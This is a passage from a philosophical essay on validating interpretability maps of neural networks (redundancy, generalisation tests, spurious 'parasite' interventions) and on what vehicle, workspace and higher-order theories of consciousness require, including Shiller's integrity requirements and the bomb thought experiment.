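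If performance stays the same after a component is removed, redundancy may be the reason. Suppose two units both register a carry, and the next stage adds 1 to the tens digit if either is active. Both take part in normal processing, but removing one does no damage because the other is enough. Some language models also have backup components that become active only when another component fails. Sutter's group acknowledge that the small loss in the addition test is therefore not conclusive. To rule out backups, an experimenter would have to remove candidates in combination, and ten candidates have 1,023 possible combinations. In the addition test, the maps that changed the answer by 1 to 9 provide the missing support, because redundancy doesn't explain why they worked.

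Testing whether a map predicts what happens with new inputs rules out the different mistake of accepting a map that has only memorised its training cases. Wu's group raised this objection to an experiment in which Makelov's group had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. A direction that always produces the second fact's answer would pass, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model recalls facts. Tests with new names revealed the same problem in maps that fitted an untrained language model.

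Testing new inputs can also show that a candidate has a different content from the one we assumed. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a network to work out whether

(A and B) or C

is true. One subspace seemed to represent the answer, with an interchange accuracy of about 78%. They sorted the inputs into groups within which swaps nearly always worked. In the largest group, A and B were almost never both true, so the answer was just the value of C. A subspace that represented only C would therefore have looked as if it represented the whole answer. A classifier could predict which group new inputs belonged to, so the boundary between the groups was not an accident of the sample. An average score of 78% would have concealed all of this.

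Parasites can pass tests on new inputs, however. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant" and asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative. They trained a map to make the answer depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food, which should have been irrelevant. The map still worked with nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, making the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other. It generalised because the model has general ways of distinguishing food from entertainment and of expressing sentiment, even though it doesn't use the first to decide the second.

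Comparing separately trained networks can rule out accidents of a single training run, but we need to know which differences between the networks to ignore. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, answer this for networks whose variables each occupy a block of several coordinates. They proved that we can re-describe the coordinates within each block in any reversible way, and move coordinates to new positions, without disturbing any causal abstraction built on those blocks. Any other re-description disturbs at least one of these abstractions.

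Their example of a re-description that fails replaces x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂ and leaves x₂ unchanged. Setting x₁ to 0 then means making the first new coordinate copy the second, much as we had to make D₂ copy D₁ in the circuit with the missing variable. The theorem therefore supports the earlier suspicion about that circuit. But it takes the division of coordinates into blocks as given, so if we start with the wrong blocks, it preserves the wrong abstractions.

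In a small artificial experiment, Zaghw and colleagues also transferred interventions between independently trained networks, and the intended effects were approximately the same. Similar success with language models would suggest that a candidate is more than a quirk of one model's starting weights. But it would not exclude parasites, because Sutter's group found that gender could steer verb number in Pythia, Qwen2 and GPT-2. Models trained on similar text are likely to learn both gender and number, so an experimenter can make the same false connection in each.

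## What theories of consciousness need from the answer

When several groupings of a network's states explain its behaviour equally well, a psychologist can use whichever is most convenient. This is harder to accept for conscious experience, because we normally think there is a fact about whether someone is in pain that doesn't depend on what researchers find convenient. How much a theory of consciousness needs a unique set of vehicles depends on its account of what an experience is.

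### Vehicle theories and process theories

*A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (O'Brien and Opie, 1999) divides computational theories of consciousness into two kinds. A *vehicle theory* holds that certain vehicles are experiences because of what they are, whatever the rest of the brain does with them. A *process theory* holds that a content becomes conscious only when the brain does something special with its vehicle.

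Their example of a process theory is Bernard Baars's *global workspace theory*. On this theory, many specialised processors in the brain work unconsciously and compete for access to a central workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winners' messages throughout the brain, and we are conscious of what it broadcasts.

Most cognitive scientists preferred process theories, partly because experiments seemed to reveal representations that nobody experienced. In 1972, Lackner and Garrett asked people to paraphrase ambiguous sentences played in one ear while words favouring one meaning played in the other. The extra words strongly influenced the paraphrases, but afterwards people could report nothing systematic about those words. O'Brien and Opie replied that people may have briefly attended to the extra words and then forgotten them. The effect did not appear in later experiments that controlled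 attention better. This reply removes some of the evidence against vehicle theories, but it gives no positive reason to accept one.

### Experience as stable patterns of activation

O'Brien and Opie's theory is that every conscious experience is a stable pattern of activation in one of the brain's networks, and that every such pattern is an experience. In their view, the weights store what a person knows but isn't currently thinking about, and are never conscious.

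A conventional program has to retrieve a stored symbol before the symbol can affect anything, so a mind that worked this way would need many active but unconscious symbols. A network's weights both store and process information, so unconscious processing can take place while the network settles, and the stable pattern it produces can be the conscious result.

The brain has many networks, so on this theory a person has many small experiences at once. O'Brien and Opie cite the case of a woman who could no longer see movement after damage to part of her cortex. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, but the rest of her vision seemed normal, and she could still perceive movement by sound and touch. They conclude that separate networks produce separate parts of experience.

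If experiences are identical to vehicles, any doubt about which states are vehicles is also a doubt about which experiences exist. One doubt is how long a pattern must last to count as a vehicle. O'Brien and Opie require the neurons in a network to fire at constant rates, and say that a network can settle many times a second. If it settles ten times a second, a neuron that fires 20 times a second produces only about two spikes per pattern, too few to distinguish a constant rate from a changing one. We could instead count spikes across many similar neurons, but then the vehicle would be the activity of a group rather than a pattern of individual firing rates.

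Other connectionists chose different vehicles. In 1986, David Rumelhart and colleagues linked consciousness to the average activity of a large set of units over a few hundred milliseconds, even if the units had not settled. Dan Lloyd later identified conscious states with patterns of activation in general. O'Brien and Opie gave three reasons for requiring stability:

- Neurons fire at random in dreamless sleep, so activity alone can't be enough for experience.
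- Before a network settles, it has no definite pattern that could have a fixed interpretation.
- Other networks need stable input to complete their own processing.

The first reason counts against Lloyd's view, but activity can be organised without being stable. The second seems mistaken, since a changing network has definite activations at each moment, and these can guide behaviour even if the network never settles. The third is the most plausible, but it concerns what other networks can do with a pattern. O'Brien and Opie insist that a pattern can be an experience without affecting other networks, because otherwise theirs would be a process theory. A stable pattern in a group of neurons with no outgoing connections would therefore be an experience, although nothing else in the brain could respond to it.

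The theory also needs a way to set the boundaries of a pattern. If a thousand neurons fire at constant rates, so does every group of 999 of them, and it would be absurd to count each of those thousand groups as an extra experience. O'Brien and Opie can appeal to the boundaries of the brain's specialised networks, but these may be vague. They also hold that a pattern never has more than one content. This conflicts with the evidence that trained networks store several contents in the same units, as the four-unit network did with *cat* and *dog*. It is unclear whether a pattern with two contents would be one experience or two.

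### What workspace and higher-order theories presuppose

Process theories face these problems too, even though they are less concerned with what the vehicles are made of. A workspace theory, for example, needs a fact about which contents the workspace broadcasts. Suppose it broadcasts D₁ (whether the shapes match) and D₂ (the right answer), the two variables in the circuit with the missing variable. As before, we can re-describe the circuit so that B₂ (whether the faces match) replaces D₂. The system is conscious of the answer on the first description and of whether the faces match on the second. The two descriptions contain the same information, but someone could be aware of the shapes and the answer without having worked out what they imply about the faces.

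A workspace theorist could answer that it depends on the processes that receive the broadcast. If they respond to D₂ directly, and none compares D₁ with D₂, the broadcast content is the answer. This is a good reply when all the receivers work the same way. If some respond to D₂ and others compare it with D₁, each kind of receiver has its own vehicle, but we still don't know what the system is experiencing.

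*Higher-order theories* hold that a state is conscious when the system has another state that represents it. For example, seeing a red tomato is conscious if the person also represents themselves as seeing red. If there is no fact about which state is the perception of red, there is also no fact about which state the higher-order state represents. Uncertainty about the first state's vehicle therefore makes the second state's content uncertain too.

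The frog's problem arises here too. A unit that responds to the perception of red will normally also correlate with red things, so it might represent either the perception or the red thing. Some higher-order theorists hold that the higher-order state determines the experience even when the state it describes doesn't exist. They therefore need less from the answer, but they still have to identify the higher-order state.

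A theory could try to do without individual vehicles by tying experience to a system's overall causal profile. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes one such view, *boundary canonical functionalism*, which treats a network and a large enough look-up table as equivalent if their complete boundary profiles are identical. But two systems with the same boundary profile can differ in what they broadcast internally, so a workspace theorist can't use this profile alone.

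The philosopher Derek Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, imagines a computer called the Number Mapper that stores a person's entire brain state as a single number. At each step it looks up that number and the latest sensory input in an enormous table, which supplies the next brain state and a behaviour. The computer would behave exactly like the person. We could define a workspace whose state depends on which number is stored, but no part of the computer does a workspace's job. If we exclude such cases by also requiring a particular internal organisation, we again have to say which internal states count.

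### Shiller's requirements for the parts of a mind

Shiller's solution is to restrict what can play the roles in a functionalist theory. He argues that the parts and their states should have *integrity*, a unity that doesn't come from the roles we assign to them. Among the forms of integrity he considers, three are central:

- **A straightforward relation to material parts.** We can judge the state of an army fairly directly from its soldiers and equipment. The state of a corporation depends on a web of contracts, debts and intentions. The parts of a conscious system should be more like the army.
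- **Causal powers of their own.** The material that makes up a part should help to bring about its changes of state, and not wait for some other mechanism to change it.
- **Persistence.** The same material should underlie the same part over time.

Shiller thinks brains do better on all three than neural networks running on ordinary computers:

| Requirement | Brain | Neural network program |
|---|---|---|
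| Relation to material parts | Patterns of firing probably correspond fairly directly to functional states | Finding a layer's activations means tracing memory addresses through the program |
| Causal powers | Neurons stimulate one another directly | Stored numbers do nothing until a processor reads and replaces them |
| Persistence | The same neurons take part for years | An activation may be in a different place in memory on each run, or even within a run |

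To support the last two requirements, Shiller imagines a machine that takes in a frozen human brain and builds another frozen brain, from new atoms, in the state the first would have reached next. Feeding each new brain back into the machine produces the same sequence of states that a living brain would go through. Shiller's intuition is that this sequence would not be conscious. A neural network program is somewhat similar because it reads one set of activations and writes the next set somewhere else.

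The intuition is not strong evidence, and Shiller claims only that the requirements are plausible. No system's testimony could confirm them, because a program with the same functional organisation as a person would say the same things about its experiences whether or not it met them. Introspection can't confirm them either, because it can rule out only requirements that humans fail.

The requirement that a part's states be physically orderly has a consequence that is hard to accept. Encrypting the stored numbers in the parts of a simulated brain that process pain would violate this requirement, and Shiller suggests that it might make the brain less likely to feel pain, although the brain would go on complaining. Someone who finds this incredible has a reason to reject the requirement, but the other requirements do not depend on it.

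### Hardware with a fixed job

Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, proposes a related measure. A system is *enbrained* to the degree that particular pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its algorithm. A system scores higher when each piece keeps the same job from moment to moment, does not do many very different jobs, and works for only that system. A chip built only to mine Bitcoin scores highly. Hardware that supplies random numbers to thousands of customers always does the same job, but it scores lower because many systems share it.

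Today's large AI models score poorly because the processors that run them are general-purpose. One processor may calculate one layer of a network and then another, or switch between different users' requests, and different processors may produce different parts of a single reply. Some experimental chips modelled on the brain, such as Intel's Loihi, keep each processor's data beside it, which makes processors more likely to keep the same roles. Shiller thinks enbrained systems would probably, but not certainly, meet his earlier requirements.

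The measure assumes that we already know the main parts of the algorithm. Suppose one circuit in the brain performs a simple comparison that contributes to vision, memory and speech. The circuit has one job if the comparison counts as a part of the mind's algorithm, but three if only those abilities do. Shiller acknowledges that a brain's score may depend on such choices, which may be partly a matter of taste. We therefore can't use the score to settle which algorithm the brain is running.

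### Would a brain meet the requirements?

Shiller considers two stricter requirements, that the material of each part be connected and that different parts share no material, but warns that human brains may fail both and so be excluded. The prefrontal cells that responded to mixtures of motion, colour and choice are a good reason to take this warning seriously.

His three main requirements are more lenient, but brains don't clearly meet them in every case. In mice, most of the neurons strongly tuned to location changed their tuning within two weeks, though the neurons themselves persisted. The brain therefore fails the persistence requirement if particular neurons must keep particular roles for weeks. It may meet the requirement if we apply it only over the second or two that an experience lasts. In Mongillo's model of working memory, a strengthened synapse does nothing until a pulse arrives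 from elsewhere, much like a stored number before a processor uses it. But when the pulse arrives, the synapse itself transmits the signal, whereas a processor has to read the number and calculate with it.

Brains therefore seem to pass if the requirements are matters of degree and apply over short periods. Even then, the requirements help more with excluding strange systems than with choosing among the vehicles within an ordinary one. Both descriptions of the circuit with the missing variable use the same two persistent wires, which have the same causal powers. D₂ has a slightly simpler relation to the wires, because it is the state of one wire, while B₂ is a relation between the two. That may be a reason to prefer D₂, but it seems a small difference on which to base what someone experiences.

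### The bomb that never explodes

Considering what a state would do in circumstances that never arise helped rule out Putnam's claim about the rock, but it may make experience depend on too much. In *Bomb Threats for Functionalists* (forthcoming in *Erkenntnis*, according to PhilPeople), Shiller asks why an influence that disrupts a brain's normal patterns of change would not remove consciousness.

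Saad's *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* describes a person standing beside a bomb that has a high chance of exploding at every millisecond and would instantly vaporise them. By luck, it never goes off. Suppose the chance is 90% each millisecond. Whatever state the person's brain is in, its most likely next state is vapour, and its normal next state has a probability of at most 10%. If having a mind requires certain states to lead reliably to others, this person no longer has one. Yet every neuron does what it would have done without the bomb, so surely the person is still conscious.

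Shiller argues that the obvious ways to exclude the bomb lead to other problems:

- We could ignore all external forces, but a brain needs some of them, such as the pressure around it.
- We could ignore only abnormal forces. What is normal may depend on evolution or on what happens to other people, so two identical brains could differ in consciousness because of distant events.
- We could ignore destructive forces, but the threat might be a magnetic device that would merely disrupt the person's vision.
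- We could hold fixed the forces that actually act on the brain. Given that there is no explosion, its normal changes become probable again. But a system that relies on varying forces from outside would then lose its functional organisation.
- We could say that the brain keeps its dispositions and that the bomb would only stop them from showing. Shiller doubts that there is always a fact about whether something removes a disposition or merely blocks it.

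Saad thinks a functionalist might develop the last answer by counting only dispositions that depend on a system's internal features. Shiller anticipates this with a version in which tiny bombs sit at the person's synapses. Saad trusts the intuition less here, because we know from driving, sport and combat that external dangers don't switch off experience, but we have no similar evidence about such severe threats inside the brain.

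In the reply he develops most fully, Saad argues that experience depends on the causal relations that actually hold between states, not on dispositions that are never exercised. The bomb causes nothing, so it makes no difference. Shiller objects that functionalists need facts about what would happen in other circumstances to keep their theory from becoming absurd. Saad answers that even without those facts, a wall and a laptop running a word processor differ greatly in what causes what.

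*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a similar worry, credited to Colin Klein, that whether a system computes depends on what could have happened, while whether it is conscious seems to depend only on what does happen. If so, the bomb is a problem for the view that running the right program is enough for consciousness, as Saad also concludes. It is less of a problem for theories that appeal to a system's actual activity, including some versions of workspace theory.

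Saad's reply is persuasive about the bomb, but it could make vehicles harder to identify. In the hand-built network that compared two pairs, only interventions distinguished the real vehicle, units 3 and 4, from unit 8. A theory restricted to actual causes would need another way to tell them apart.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* responds to Tim Maudlin's older puzzle about why unused machinery should matter to present experience. It offers a compromise: dispositions count, but only if they belong to parts that the system's own causal structure picks out. Idle parts don't qualify, so the view would presumably ignore bombs that never explode, even those at the synapses. But it can't be used to show that a system has a unique division into parts, because it assumes one.

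### If there is no fact about the vehicles

If several groupings of a brain's states remain equally good after every test, one option is to accept that experience is indeterminate too. Shiller has some sympathy for this view, which he attributes to Peter Carruthers, and cites David Papineau for the idea that physicalist functionalism may unavoidably make consciousness vague. Borderline cases of consciousness are fairly easy to believe in, perhaps as someone falls asleep, but it is harder to believe that there is no fact about whether a fully awake person is experiencing matching faces or only an answer. Asking them wouldn't help, because they would give the same report under either grouping.

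A second option is that experience depends on something coarser than individual vehicles. On behalf of functionalists, Saad suggests *interpretationism*, on which a person's experiences are those assigned by the best overall interpretation of their functional states. The best interpretation balances simplicity against making the person as rational as possible. The person beside the bomb is then conscious, since their behaviour makes as much sense with the bomb there as without it. But some differences in experience have nothing to do with rationality. Someone who saw every colour inverted might be just as rational as we are, so the interpretation would not settle which colours they see. Saad suggests that chance might select among the best interpretations, but this fits most naturally with dualism, the view that experience is something additional to the physical world.

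The remaining option is to add a physical condition that selects one grouping. Shiller's requirements are such conditions, as is Chalmers's suggestion that each variable should have its own region, though Shiller notes that Chalmers did not fully endorse it. O'Brien and Opie also give physical structure a central role. They deny that a digital simulation of a network has experiences, because a list of numbers describing a pattern of activation is not that pattern, just as a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. A functionalist can accept some conditions of this sort without requiring neurons, since the parts of a silicon Martian could also persist, keep their roles and act directly on one another.
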